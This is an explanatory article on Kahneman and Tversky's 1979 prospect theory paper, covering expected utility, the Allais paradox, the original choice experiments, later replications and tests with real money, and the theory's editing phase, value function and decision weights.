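# Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper "Prospect Theory: An Analysis of Decision under Risk"

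## Expected utility, the Allais paradox and the making of the paper, to 1978

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argue that people's choices between options with uncertain outcomes systematically depart from expected utility theory, which economists had long used to describe such choices. They propose an alternative theory. Economists and psychologists still read the paper because much of behavioural economics, the part of economics that draws on psychology, developed from it. Starmer and Sugden (2025), in *What Daniel Kahneman thought about economics*, cite a ranking that puts it second among all economics papers from 1970 to 2002 by citations up to 2006.

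### Expected utility theory and its three tenets

In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed that a gamble's worth depends on the utility of its possible outcomes, meaning their value to the person taking it, and not just on the sums of money. To evaluate a gamble, one multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. Under this theory, people choose the option with the highest total.

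Suppose a person owns 3,600 and their utility for money is the square root of their total wealth. They can take a gamble with an even chance of winning 2,800 or nothing. Winning would raise their wealth to 6,400, which has a utility of 80; otherwise it would stay at 3,600, which has a utility of 60. The gamble's expected utility is ½ × 80 + ½ × 60 = 70, the same as the utility of owning 4,900 for certain. The person therefore values the gamble as much as a gift of 1,300, although its average payoff is 1,400, and would prefer a sure 1,350 to the gamble.

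Kahneman and Tversky call such a gamble a prospect. They write (x₁, p₁; … ; xₙ, pₙ) for a prospect that yields x₁ with probability p₁, and so on. They omit zero outcomes, so (4,000, .80) is an 80% chance of 4,000 and a 20% chance of nothing. They divide the theory, as economists apply it, into three tenets, all of which appear in the example.

Under the expectation rule, the utility of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability: U(x₁, p₁; … ; xₙ, pₙ) = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ). A rise in an outcome's probability from 10% to 11% therefore counts the same as a rise from 99% to 100%.

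Asset integration means that people add each outcome to what they already own before judging it. At wealth w, a person accepts a prospect if U(w + x₁, p₁; … ; w + xₙ, pₙ) is greater than u(w). Utility thus depends on final wealth, and the same gamble can be worth different amounts to people who differ only in wealth. With the same square-root utility, a person who owned nothing would value the chance of 2,800 at only 700.

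Risk aversion means preferring a sure amount to any gamble with the same average payoff. In expected utility theory, people are risk averse exactly when their utility function is concave, meaning that it flattens as wealth grows. In the example, the first 1,400 of the prize adds 10.7 to utility and the second adds only 9.3. The theory itself does not require concavity, but economists assumed it in most applications because risk aversion seemed so common.

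In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the expectation rule from a few axioms about preference, which revived the theory as a standard of rational choice. The most important axiom for what follows is the substitution axiom, which holds that if a person prefers B to A, they must also prefer a chance p of getting B to the same chance of getting A. Someone who would rather have an apple than an orange should rather hold a one-in-four ticket for an apple than a one-in-four ticket for an orange. The axiom is hard to dispute, and most decision theorists of the 1970s accepted it. They believed that reasonable people would want to obey the axioms and that most people did so most of the time. Kahneman and Tversky set out to refute only the belief that most people usually obeyed them.

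### Allais's paradox

The French economist Maurice Allais had already given reason to doubt it. In an article in *Econometrica* in 1953 he asked readers to consider two choices, with prizes in francs:

| | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | A: 100 million for certain | B: 500 million with probability .10, 100 million with probability .89, nothing with probability .01 |
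| Second choice | C: 100 million with probability .11, otherwise nothing | D: 500 million with probability .10, otherwise nothing |

The common answers are A in the first choice and D in the second. Many people feel that it would be foolish to risk a certain fortune for the sake of a larger one, while between an 11% chance and a 10% chance they see little difference and go for the bigger prize. Counting in millions and setting u(0) = 0, the two answers imply:

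A over B: u(100) > .10u(500) + .89u(100), and so .11u(100) > .10u(500).

D over C: .10u(500) > .11u(100).

The two lines contradict each other whatever the utility function looks like, so no degree of risk aversion can reconcile the choices with the theory. Splitting each option into an 11% part and an 89% part makes the source of the conflict easier to see. In the 11% part, A and C both give 100 million for sure, while B and D both give a 10 in 11 chance of 500 million. In the 89% part, A and B both give 100 million, and C and D both give nothing. The 89% part is therefore the same on both sides of each choice, and a person who follows the axioms ignores it. Real people evidently do not ignore it, because in the first choice it makes A a certainty.

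In *Prospect Theory*, a technical report that preceded the *Econometrica* paper, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) noted that people typically violate expected utility theory when they face Allais's problems, and that many stand by their answers even after someone has shown them the conflict with the axioms. Carelessness therefore does not explain these answers. Kahneman and Tversky went on to show that the effect does not depend on enormous prizes, using sums of about a month's family income.

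Allais and several later theorists held that the common answers were reasonable and that the axioms had to change. Tversky dismissed this view and called such theorists "lawyers for the misguided", a phrase that Starmer and Sugden quote from Kahneman's popular book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). He and Kahneman preferred to keep the axioms as a logic of rational choice and to write a separate theory of what people do.

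### Markowitz and Edwards

Others had already altered parts of the theory. In "The Utility of Wealth" (1952), the economist Harry Markowitz proposed that utility depends on gains and losses relative to a person's present position, rather than on final wealth. He also noticed that people sometimes seek risk, among losses as well as gains, so he drew a utility curve with both convex and concave parts on each side of zero. But he kept the expectation rule. The two lines of algebra above still hold if u is a function of changes in wealth, so Markowitz's theory cannot explain the Allais paradox or any other case in which people do not weight utilities by their probabilities.

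In 1962 the psychologist Ward Edwards replaced the probabilities in the formula with more general weights, which do not have to add up to one. This removes the contradiction, because a person can consistently choose both A and D if the weights for .89 and .11 sum to less than one. Weights alone leave another problem unsolved. Suppose that two people face the same final amounts with the same probabilities, but one would get there by winning money and the other by losing it. A theory that uses weights but still attaches utility to final wealth predicts the same choice for both. Kahneman and Tversky later found opposite choices.

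Kahneman and Tversky credited Markowitz and Edwards by name for these ideas in 1979. In the earlier report, they also credited Edwards with a 1954 discussion of the reference point, the level from which people count outcomes as gains or losses. Starmer and Sugden conclude that earlier writers had proposed each main property of prospect theory in some form, but that the combination was new.

### Two psychologists

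The collaboration began at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. In the spring of 1969, Tversky was a guest in Kahneman's graduate seminar, Applications of Psychology. According to Vanity Fair's *Bond of Brilliance* (2016), this surprised the dozen or so students, because Kahneman never had guests and Tversky's work was about as far from practical problems as a psychologist's could be.

Kahneman and Tversky's training had little in common. Heukelom (2005), in *The Origin of Prospect Theory, or Testing the Intuitive Statistician*, traces Kahneman's interests to his years as a psychologist in the Israeli army, where he rated officer candidates with great confidence and then learned from the training school that his ratings predicted almost nothing. He called this the illusion of validity. During the 1960s he ran a vision laboratory and used pupil size to measure mental effort. Tversky belonged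 to mathematical psychology, a field concerned with measuring things like preference and belief, and had run experiments on gambles. In a 1967 experiment, he found that a version of expected utility theory with subjective probabilities, the kind of theory he later criticised with Kahneman, described people's choices better than its rivals did.

That difference carried over into the work on risk. "Of the two of us, Amos Tversky was the decision theorist," Kahneman told the philosopher Catherine Herfeld in 2014 (Herfeld, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman*). Kahneman had never taken much interest in theories of how people ought to choose, and he left the axioms to Tversky. He recalled that Tversky introduced him to von Neumann and Morgenstern's derivation as "an object of awe". Kahneman did not share that awe, and he thought this was an advantage because he could see problems that Tversky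 could not.

Early on, Kahneman asked Tversky why decision theorists made utility depend on levels of wealth when people seem to respond to changes. This puzzled him because he was a student of perception. Water at a given temperature feels warm or cold depending on what the hand is used to, and the eye registers differences in brightness better than absolute levels. Tversky, who knew the literature, remembered Markowitz's proposal to define utility on changes in wealth, and they quickly decided that it was the right approach.

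Kahneman and Tversky usually worked by sitting together for hours, "inventing simple decision problems and asking ourselves how we would choose", as Kahneman put it in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. If both felt drawn to an answer that violated expected utility theory, the problem became a candidate for a questionnaire. Starmer and Sugden point out that this account is incomplete, since the project started from regularities that Allais had found in other people's choices. They also observe that Kahneman liked to distinguish prospect theory from earlier economics, though by his own account one economist had supplied the puzzle and another the main clue.

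Kahneman recalled that he and Tversky began by looking for a psychological account of Allais's paradox. Heukelom instead traces the 1979 paper to their research on heuristics, the rules of thumb by which people judge how likely something is. They had worked on these at the Oregon Research Institute from 1971 and summed up the results in *Science* in 1974. On Heukelom's view, the 1979 paper extends the same programme to expected utility, the theory economists favoured. Both projects do compare what people do with a formal standard and look for systematic errors. But Kahneman's recollection fits the content of the paper better. The experimenters state all the probabilities in the choice problems, and Kahneman and Tversky assume that respondents believe them, so mistakes in judging likelihood cannot explain the answers.

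Kahneman and Tversky both thought they did better work together than apart. In his autobiographical essay for the Nobel Foundation, Kahneman wrote of "a joint mind that was better than our separate minds" (quoted in Social Science Space's obituary, *Daniel Kahneman, 1934-2024*, 2024). The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, who knew their research well, agreed. In *Kahneman, Tversky, and Kahneman-Tversky* (2024), he calls their joint research their most original and most influential.

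### From "Value Theory" to *Econometrica*

By 1975 Kahneman and Tversky had a draft titled "Value Theory". The economist Richard Thaler, who read a copy, recalls that title in his memoir *Misbehaving*. The name "Prospect Theory" appears on the April 1977 technical report they wrote for Decision Research, a research firm in Oregon, with funding from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. Social Science Space describes the new name as "a bit of marketing flair", and Kahneman explained in his Nobel essay that a distinctive label would help if the theory ever became well known.

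The 1977 report already contains much of the final theory, including a value curve for gains and losses that is steeper for losses, and a set of weights that replace probabilities. Some of the differences are in vocabulary. In the report, Kahneman and Tversky call the weights "uncertainty weights" and describe them as a person's readiness to gamble on an event, as distinct from belief in it. Someone may be sure that a fair coin has a one-half chance of landing heads and still give that chance a weight other than one half. In 1979 they used the term "decision weights" instead and credited the concept to the economist William Fellner. They defined these weights more neutrally, by the impact of a probability on the value of a prospect.

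Another change of label also changed how a result was explained. The report describes a "reference effect", in which people choose differently between options that are identical in final wealth if one description presents them as gains and the other as losses. In the two problems that showed this, respondents first received an imaginary bonus of 1,000 or 2,000 and then chose between a sure amount and a gamble. Kahneman and Tversky got the same pattern of answers when they swapped the bonuses, a useful check that they left out when they discussed these problems in 1979. By then they treated the result as an example of the "isolation effect", the tendency to ignore whatever the options have in common. People ignore the bonus because it is common to both options, just as they ignore the shared first stage of a two-stage lottery. The new label made a finding about wealth one case of a more general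 habit of simplifying.

The largest addition to the report was the editing phase, the first stage of choice in the published theory, in which people simplify the options before they value them. Kahneman recalled in his Nobel essay that the idea came late, while they were preparing the final version and trying to forestall every objection that a hostile graduate student might raise. Their formula implied that two separate 1% chances of winning $100 were worth more than a single 2% chance of winning it. Nobody would choose that way, so they supposed that people first add up the chances of identical outcomes, and then they worked out several similar operations. Kahneman later considered the editing phase a "truly significant advance" because it made explicit that people choose between mental representations of the options, not between objective states of the world.

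The published paper also omits the report's closing section on how people ought to choose. In that section, Kahneman and Tversky argue that if people feel changes more keenly than levels of wealth, any theory of rational choice must take account of it. This fits poorly with what Kahneman told Herfeld nearly four decades later, that the two of them had never really changed their minds about the appeal of utility theory as an ideal. In the published paper, they call the consequences of their theory "normatively unacceptable" and add that people normally correct inconsistent preferences once they notice them. Starmer and Sugden suspect that a critical referee prompted this last concession. The report gives some support to their suspicion, since it lacks the concession and mentions respondents who refused to change their answers. But Kahneman and Tversky may equally have added the concession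 themselves in the seven months before they submitted the paper.

Kahneman and Tversky sent the paper to *Econometrica* because, Kahneman said, the best papers on decision-making had appeared there, including Allais's, and they wanted to be in that company. He said they had no wish to influence economics, but he thought the identical text in *Psychological Review* would have had little effect on economists. As a rough comparison, Edwards had published his weights in *Psychological Review* in 1962, and the follow-up experiments that Kahneman and Tversky cite came from psychologists writing in psychology journals. *Econometrica* received the manuscript in November 1977 and the final revision in March 1978, and published it as the opening article of its March 1979 issue.

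## The choice experiments and their repetition in 19 countries

The first half of the paper centers on twelve numbered choice problems, four of which also appear with losses in place of gains. Kahneman and Tversky gave them to students and university faculty, most of them in Israel, in anonymous questionnaires. A typical problem offered a choice between a 50% chance to win 1,000 and a certain 450. The amounts were in Israeli pounds, and the median family then took home about 3,000 pounds a month. No real money was involved. Kahneman and Tversky asked respondents to imagine that they really faced each choice and told them that there was no correct answer.

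Each booklet held at most a dozen problems. The order of the problems and the left-right position of the options varied between booklets, so that neither could account for a majority choice. Groups at the University of Stockholm and the University of Michigan also answered some of the problems, with essentially the same results. The published problems are a selection, and Kahneman and Tversky wrote that they had observed every effect in several other problems with different amounts and probabilities.

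### The certainty effect

Problems 1 and 2 are a version of Allais's paradox with moderate prizes. In Problem 1, 72 respondents chose between 2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Of these, 82% chose the certain 2,400. For Problem 2, Kahneman and Tversky removed a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, which left a 34% chance of 2,400 against a 33% chance of 2,500. This time, 83% chose the gamble on 2,500. By the same algebra as in Allais's case, the first majority choice implies that .34u(2,400) exceeds .33u(2,500), and the second implies the reverse. Because 61% of respondents made both majority choices, most individuals contradicted expected utility theory, and the conflict is not a result of pooling different people's answers.

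Problems 3 and 4 make the same point with simpler gambles. Offered (4,000, .80) or 3,000 for sure, 80% of 95 respondents took the 3,000, although the gamble pays 3,200 on average. Offered (4,000, .20) or (3,000, .25), 65% took the chance of 4,000. With u(0) = 0, these answers imply:

3,000 over (4,000, .80): u(3,000) > .80u(4,000), and so u(3,000)/u(4,000) > 4/5.

(4,000, .20) over (3,000, .25): .20u(4,000) > .25u(3,000), and so u(3,000)/u(4,000) < 4/5.

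No utility function can fit the majority choices in both Problem 3 and Problem 4. The two problems directly test the substitution axiom, because each option in Problem 4 is equivalent to a 25% chance of getting an option in Problem 3. Dividing the chance of winning by four evidently reduced an option's appeal more when it turned a certainty into a 25% chance than when it turned an 80% chance into 20%. Kahneman and Tversky call this the certainty effect: people give sure outcomes extra weight compared with probable ones. They found it with holidays as well as money. When offered a guaranteed week in England or a 50% chance of a three-week tour of England, France and Italy, 78% chose the week. When the chances fell to 10% for the week and 5% for the tour, 67% chose the tour.

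People also broke the axiom when neither option was certain. In Problem 7, 86% of 66 respondents preferred a 90% chance of winning 3,000 to a 45% chance of winning 6,000. In Problem 8 the prizes were the same but the chances were tiny, and 73% preferred a 0.1% chance of 6,000 to a 0.2% chance of 3,000. The larger prize is half as likely as the smaller one in both problems, so an expected utility maximiser would choose the same prize in both. Kahneman and Tversky inferred from such cases that a person who is indifferent between a small chance of a large prize and a larger chance of a smaller prize will prefer the large prize if both chances are cut by the same factor.

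### The reflection effect

Kahneman and Tversky then turned the gains in four of these problems into losses of the same size.

| Problems | Options | Majority choice for gains | Majority choice for losses | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3′ | 4,000 at .80, or 3,000 for sure | 3,000 for sure (80%) | 4,000 at .80 (92%) | 95 |
| 4 and 4′ | 4,000 at .20, or 3,000 at .25 | 4,000 at .20 (65%) | 3,000 at .25 (58%, not significant) | 95 |
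| 7 and 7′ | 6,000 at .45, or 3,000 at .90 | 3,000 at .90 (86%) | 6,000 at .45 (92%) | 66 |
| 8 and 8′ | 6,000 at .001, or 3,000 at .002 | 6,000 at .001 (73%) | 3,000 at .002 (70%) | 66 |

In every row, the majority preference reversed when gains became losses, a pattern that Kahneman and Tversky call the reflection effect. Most people chose a sure gain of 3,000 over an 80% chance of gaining 4,000. When the same amounts were losses, most chose the gamble over the sure loss of 3,000, even though its expected loss was larger, at 3,200.

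The choices between losses also rule out another explanation of the certainty effect. Several economists, including Allais and Markowitz, had suggested that people like a high average payoff and dislike variance. This could explain Problems 3 and 4. A sure 3,000 has no variance, which might make up for its lower average, while (3,000, .25) and (4,000, .20) are both uncertain and differ less in variance. But a sure loss of 3,000 has a better average and less variance than an 80% risk of losing 4,000, so people with these tastes should always accept it, and only 8% did. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that certainty makes losses more unpleasant just as it makes gains more attractive.

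The table reports majorities, which need not mean that the same individuals reversed their preferences. If the same 95 people answered both versions of Problem 3, at least 72% of them must have switched from the sure gain to the risky loss, because groups of 80% and 92% overlap by at least that much. For Problem 4 the same reasoning guarantees only 23%. Nobody can now check the real numbers, because the raw data are lost, according to Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*

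When later researchers asked the same people about both gains and losses, the effect looked much less regular. *Reflection in Preferences for Multioutcome Lotteries* (Schneider and Lopes, 1985) reviews three experiments that John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker published in 1980. In each, people chose between a gamble and a sure amount equal to its average payoff. Two of the experiments, which varied the amounts and probabilities systematically, showed no consistent reversal among groups or individuals. In the third, more than 200 people considered three pairs of options. Well over half reversed their preference in each pair, but the majority preference reversed significantly in only one. People most often switched from caution with gains to risk with losses, but some switched from risk to caution, and these opposite switches offset each other in the totals.

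Schneider and Lopes also cite a study in which John Payne and colleagues gave 128 experienced managers one pair of gambles, once as gains and once as losses. For gains, 62% of the managers' choices were risk averse, and for losses 59% were risk seeking. 33% of the managers showed both patterns, slightly fewer than the 37% expected if their answers about gains and losses were unrelated. As a group, the managers behaved roughly as Kahneman and Tversky described, but the result gives no reason to think that caution about gains and boldness about losses go together in the same person.

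### Probabilistic insurance

Problem 9 casts doubt on whether the popularity of insurance shows that the utility of money is concave. Economists had regarded it as strong evidence, since people pay more for a policy than they can expect to get back. Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 Stanford students to imagine being indifferent about buying a policy on their property because it was barely worth its price. The insurer then offers a new policy at half the premium. If damage happens on an odd day of the month, the customer pays the other half and the insurer covers the whole loss. If it happens on an even day, the insurer refunds the payment and the customer bears the loss. Eighty percent of the students turned down this "probabilistic insurance".

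Expected utility theory with a concave utility function implies that the students should have accepted the probabilistic policy. Suppose full insurance costs 100. Someone who is indifferent between full insurance and no insurance should be just as happy to let a coin toss decide between them. If damage occurs, the coin toss and the probabilistic policy both give an even chance of full cover for 100 or an uncovered loss. If no damage occurs, the coin toss costs either 100 or nothing, while the probabilistic policy costs exactly 50. A risk-averse person prefers the certain 50, so the probabilistic policy is better than the coin toss and therefore better than full insurance. The argument relies on both the expectation rule and concavity, so at least one of them fails for the students who refused.

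Kahneman and Tversky point out that many precautions work like this policy. Installing a burglar alarm, buying new tyres and giving up smoking all take money or effort, and they reduce a risk without removing it. The answers suggest that people value a reduction in the probability of a loss from p to p/2 less than the further reduction from p/2 to zero. Kahneman and Tversky also conjectured that people would prefer a policy that always covers theft and never covers fire to one that covers everything some of the time, even if the overall chance of an uncovered loss is the same. They did not test this, but it led them to ask whether describing a choice differently can change people's answers when the probabilities and outcomes stay the same.

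### The isolation effect

Problem 10 is a two-stage game. There is a 75% chance that the game ends in the first stage with nothing, and a 25% chance of reaching the second stage, where the player gets either 3,000 for sure or an 80% chance of 4,000. Players must choose between these before the game starts. Overall, they are choosing between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, the same choice as in Problem 4. In Problem 4, 35% chose the 3,000 option. In the two-stage version, 78% of 141 respondents did, almost the same share as in Problem 3, where the 3,000 was certain from the start.

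Kahneman and Tversky attribute this to the isolation effect. Once people ignore the shared first stage, the 3,000 feels certain, although the player will probably not get past that stage. People who choose 3,000 in both Problem 3 and Problem 10 obey the substitution axiom, but they violate the more basic assumption that only the final outcomes and their probabilities matter. Kahneman and Tversky suggest that an investor in a risky venture may likewise prefer a fixed return to a share of the earnings because the fixed return seems safe, even though it is paid only if the venture succeeds.

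Problems 11 and 12, the bonus problems from the 1977 report, vary the outcomes in a similar way. One group of 70 respondents imagined that they had received 1,000 on top of whatever they owned, and then chose between a sure gain of 500 and an even chance of gaining 1,000 or nothing. Of these, 84% chose the sure gain. Another group of 68 imagined that they had received 2,000, and chose between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing. In this group, 69% chose the gamble. Counting the initial amount, both groups had the same choice, between 1,500 extra for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000 extra.

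Kahneman and Tversky concluded from this result that people attach value to changes in wealth, and they call this conclusion the cornerstone of their theory. The reflection effect alone might still be explained by a utility curve for final wealth, because a person who wins 3,000 ends up richer than one who loses 3,000, and the curve might bend one way above present wealth and the other way below it. In Problems 11 and 12 the final amounts are identical, so no utility curve for final wealth can explain opposite choices.

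### Hypothetical and real money

The respondents had nothing at stake, so they may have answered carelessly or imagined themselves bolder or more cautious than they are. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged this problem but replied that the other methods were no better. Observers of real economic behaviour cannot measure people's probabilities and utilities well enough to test expected utility theory closely, and laboratory experiments with real money usually involve small, artificial gambles repeated many times. Hypothetical questions can deal with large sums. If people often know how they would act and have no special reason to hide it, they argued, then common and systematic violations of the theory are presumptive evidence against it.

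The results of later experiments with real money vary by effect. In *Testing Between Alternative Models of Choice Under Uncertainty* (1990), Battalio, Kagel and Jiranyakul gave students in Texas some of the same gambles with and without payment. The students were generally more cautious with real money at stake, but the overall differences between gains and losses remained. One test resembled Problems 11 and 12. Some students started with $5 and could add $14 for sure, while others started with $30 and could give up $11 for sure, so both would finish with $19. The alternative was a gamble that would leave them with $10 or $30. Of the 30 students who saw the sure amount as a gain, 23 chose it, compared with 16 of the 32 who saw it as a loss. In a similar pair of questions, the difference was not statistically significant.

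The evidence for the reflection effect is weaker. Laury and Holt (2005), in *Further Reflections on Prospect Theory*, gave each participant a list of ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, once with gains and once with losses. Those playing for real money first earned an average of $43 in another task, so that they had something to lose. With hypothetical payoffs, 26% of participants were risk averse for gains and risk seeking for losses. With real payoffs, only 13% were, and the most common pattern was risk aversion for both. When Laury and Holt multiplied the amounts by 15, the share fell to 19% with hypothetical payoffs and 9% with real ones.

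These low rates depend partly on how one classifies people near the middle. Even with real money, participants made fewer safe choices for losses than for gains, and on average they were close to neutral about risky losses. If everyone whose choices were neutral is counted in favour of prospect theory, 45% reflect with small real payoffs and 56% with large ones. *Prospect Theory in Choice and Pricing Tasks*, by Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund, shows that the method of asking also matters. With real payoffs, people showed the predicted attitudes to risk when they priced gambles, but not when they chose between a gamble and its average payoff.

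The evidence for the Allais paradox depends on the size of the stakes. In Glenn Harrison's 1994 experiment (*An Experimental Note on the Allais Paradox and Monetary Incentives*), real payment reduced violations of expected utility theory from 35% to 15%, or from seven people to three in groups of 20. Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues ran a much larger test with 955 students in Nairobi (*How Real is Hypothetical?*, 2024). In the high-stakes version, the certain prize was 10,000 Kenyan shillings, the median participant's monthly income, and the largest prize was 50,000. The low-stakes prizes were a hundredth as large. Expected utility theory predicts the same share of safe choices in both of Allais's problems.

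| Stakes | Safe choice when it is certain | Safe choice when both options are uncertain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, real | 14.8% | 5.1% | 9.8 points |
| Low, hypothetical | 27.5% | 10.6% | 16.9 points |
| High, real | 56.0% | 31.8% | 24.1 points |
| High, hypothetical | 47.8% | 17.0% | 30.8 points |

Raising the real stakes made the violations more common, and large hypothetical stakes produced results closer to those for large real stakes than small real payments did. This supports Kahneman and Tversky's decision to use large hypothetical sums, which were also around a month's income. The support is limited, however, because people underestimated how cautious they would be with a large real prize, and the gap of 24.1 points for large hypothetical stakes was not statistically closer to the 30.8 for large real stakes than to the 9.8 for small real payments.

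The effects also depend on the numbers in the problem. Blavatskyy and colleagues collected 143 versions of the comparison in Problems 3 and 4 and found the usual effect in 85, no effect in 43 and the reverse in 15. The usual effect was more likely with large hypothetical sums, a smaller prize close to the larger one, and plainly stated probabilities, all of which are features of Problems 3 and 4. In a companion study, *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (2022), Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko reviewed 81 experiments on that paradox. They call it "a fragile empirical finding" and identify the same conditions. The prizes in Problems 1 and 2 are very close, at 2,400 and 2,500. Unlike the Kenyan experiment, the 143 versions suggest that larger real payoffs weaken the effect, but in half of the paid versions the top prize was no more than about $34.

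### The replication of 2019

*Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri et al., 2020) reports a repetition of most of the original problems, run online in the summer of 2019 with 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. The researchers scaled the amounts to household income in each country, and every participant answered all 17 problems. They left out the problems with holidays as prizes, because the appeal of the holidays might vary from country to country, and the problem on probabilistic insurance, because they feared its long description would test reading comprehension instead.

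Taking all countries together, Ruggeri et al. replicated the results of 16 of the 17 problems. The exception was Problem 4, where 51% chose the 20% chance of 4,000, compared with 65% in the original. They also tested 13 contrasts between pairs of problems, and 12 replicated. These contrasts matter more than the individual problems because the case against expected utility theory depends on them. The contrasts for the certainty and isolation effects replicated in every country. They include the contrast between Problems 3 and 4, because people still chose the 3,000 much more often when it was certain. In 77% of the country-level results, the effect was smaller than in 1979.

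The contrast that failed was the reflection effect in Problems 4 and 4′. Participants split almost evenly over both the gains and the losses, and Ruggeri et al. reasonably point out that people without a preference have nothing to reverse. The original majority for losses had not been significant either. But the reflection effect was also the least reliable effect overall. It replicated 73% of the time across all its contrasts and countries, while the other effects replicated everywhere. The results also differed by recruitment method, with all 13 contrasts replicating among the roughly three-quarters of participants who had not come through a paid survey platform.

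Because each participant answered every problem, Ruggeri et al. could also examine each person's answers in pairs. Prospect theory was consistent with 91% of these pairs and expected utility theory with 44%. However, prospect theory allows three of the four possible combinations of answers to a pair of problems, so random answers would fit it 75% of the time. The direction in which people violated expected utility theory is better evidence for prospect theory, since 47% of all pairs did so in the way prospect theory predicts and only 9% in the opposite way.

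Ruggeri et al. repeated the experiments with hypothetical money, so their results cannot show whether people would make the same choices with their own money. If hypothetical questions make people more willing to gamble to avoid losses, as Laury and Holt's results suggest, they would do so in all 19 countries, and a larger sample would only measure the bias more precisely. Ruggeri et al. also kept the original probabilities and prize ratios, so their results do not show how often the effects would appear in problems that Kahneman and Tversky had not selected as illustrations.

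## Editing, value and decision weights in the 1979 theory

In the second half of the paper, Kahneman and Tversky propose a theory to explain these choices. In the theory, people first simplify the options in an editing phase. They then give each option a value in an evaluation phase and choose the one with the highest value.

### The editing phase

Editing starts with coding, in which people treat each outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. This point is usually what they currently own, but the wording of the options and people's expectations can move it.

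In combination, people treat two 25% chances of 200 as one 50% chance of 200. In segregation, they separate any certain part of an option from the risky part. The prospect (300, .80; 200, .20) pays at least 200, so people see it as a sure 200 plus an 80% chance of another 100. Similarly, (−400, .40; −100, .60) becomes a sure loss of 100 plus a 40% risk of losing 300 more.

Cancellation, the operation behind the isolation effect, applies to several options at once. People may drop a first stage or bonus that the options share, or an outcome that has the same probability in both. For example, (200, .20; 100, .50; −50, .30) and (200, .20; 150, .50; −100, .30) both include a 20% chance of 200. Dropping that outcome leaves a choice between (100, .50; −50, .30) and (150, .50; −100, .30).

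Simplification mostly means rounding, so that a 49% chance of 101 becomes an even chance of 100. It also includes ignoring extremely unlikely outcomes. Finally, people check whether one option dominates another, meaning that it is at least as good in every respect and better in some. They reject dominated options without evaluating them further.

The order of these operations can affect the result. Suppose someone compares (500, .20; 101, .49) with (500, .15; 99, .51). If they first round the second part of each option to an even chance of 100, the first option clearly dominates, because it has a better chance of 500 and is otherwise the same. If they look for dominance before rounding, they may miss it, because the 101 has a lower probability than the 99. The first option is still better, since it has a higher chance of paying at least any given amount up to 500, but seeing this requires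 adding the probabilities within each option.

Kahneman and Tversky did not study the order of editing. They kept to problems in which the options needed no further editing or the result of editing was obvious. Their examples are therefore clear, but the theory makes no definite prediction when people could edit the options in more than one way. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) renamed the first phase "framing" and acknowledged that there was still no formal theory of it.

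### The two equations

The evaluation phase uses two scales. The value function v gives each gain or loss x a subjective value v(x), and the weighting function π gives each probability p a decision weight π(p). For most prospects with up to two non-zero outcomes, the overall value is:

(1) V(x, p; y, q) = π(p)v(x) + π(q)v(y)

Here v(0) = 0, π(0) = 0 and π(1) = 1. If every decision weight equalled its probability, the equation would be the expectation rule applied to gains and losses. In an appendix, Kahneman and Tversky sketch axioms from which the equation follows. One of them, which they introduced for the purpose, concerns equal chances of different prizes. For example, if a 10% chance of x together with a 10% chance of y is exactly as good as a 10% chance of z, the same must be true when all three chances are 20%.

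Equation (1) covers prospects that might pay nothing and prospects that mix gains with losses. A different rule applies when every possible outcome is a gain, or every one is a loss. In that case people first segregate the smaller amount, y, which they are certain to receive or pay:

(2) V(x, p; y, q) = v(y) + π(p)[v(x) − v(y)]

For example, V(400, .25; 100, .75) = v(100) + π(.25)[v(400) − v(100)]. The sure 100 counts in full, and the decision weight applies only to the extra value of getting 400.

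The theory needs a second rule because the weights of two probabilities that add up to one usually add up to less than one. Suppose that π(.50) is .42. Equation (1) would then make an even chance of 100 or 101 worth about 84% as much as a sure 100, even though it never pays less. Equation (2) avoids this. If the weights did add up to one, both equations would give the same answer. Tversky and Kahneman later pointed out that in equation (2) an outcome's weight already depends on its rank. The larger gain gets π(p), and the smaller one gets 1 − π(p).

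### The value function

Strictly speaking, the value of a gain or loss also depends on how rich a person is. Kahneman and Tversky compared attitudes to money with a book in which each page shows the value function at a different level of wealth. They thought a single value function was usually enough, because moderate differences in wealth have little effect on preferences between gambles. By their account, most people across a wide range of wealth value a 50% chance of winning 1,000 at between 300 and 400.

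The function is generally concave for gains and often convex for losses, so a given amount matters less the further it is from the reference point. The difference between gaining 100 and gaining 200 seems larger than the difference between gaining 1,100 and gaining 1,200, and the same is true of losses. Problems 13 and 13′ test this with gambles. Of 68 respondents, 82% preferred (4,000, .25; 2,000, .25) to (6,000, .25). When the amounts were losses, 70% of 64 respondents preferred the single 25% risk of losing 6,000. Every probability is .25, so π(.25) cancels out of equation (1) and leaves:

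Gains: v(6,000) < v(4,000) + v(2,000).

Losses: v(−6,000) > v(−4,000) + v(−2,000).

Both inequalities fit the proposed curve, but they depend on equation (1) being correct. Splitting the 6,000 also doubles the chance of winning something. People who care about that chance might therefore choose the split prize even if their value function were a straight line.

Kahneman and Tversky allowed for exceptions to this shape. A person who needs $60,000 to buy a house may value that sum far more than a slightly smaller one. A loss may be especially painful if it would force someone to sell their home.

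The function is also steeper for losses than for gains, though no numbered problem in the paper tests this. Kahneman and Tversky support it mainly by remarking that most people find even-chance bets to win or lose the same amount "distinctly unattractive" and dislike them more as the stakes rise. If x is larger than y, equation (1) then implies v(y) + v(−y) > v(x) + v(−x), because the equal weights cancel. Setting y to zero gives v(x) < −v(−x), so a loss has a larger effect on value than an equal gain. Letting y approach x shows that the curve is steeper at −x than at x.

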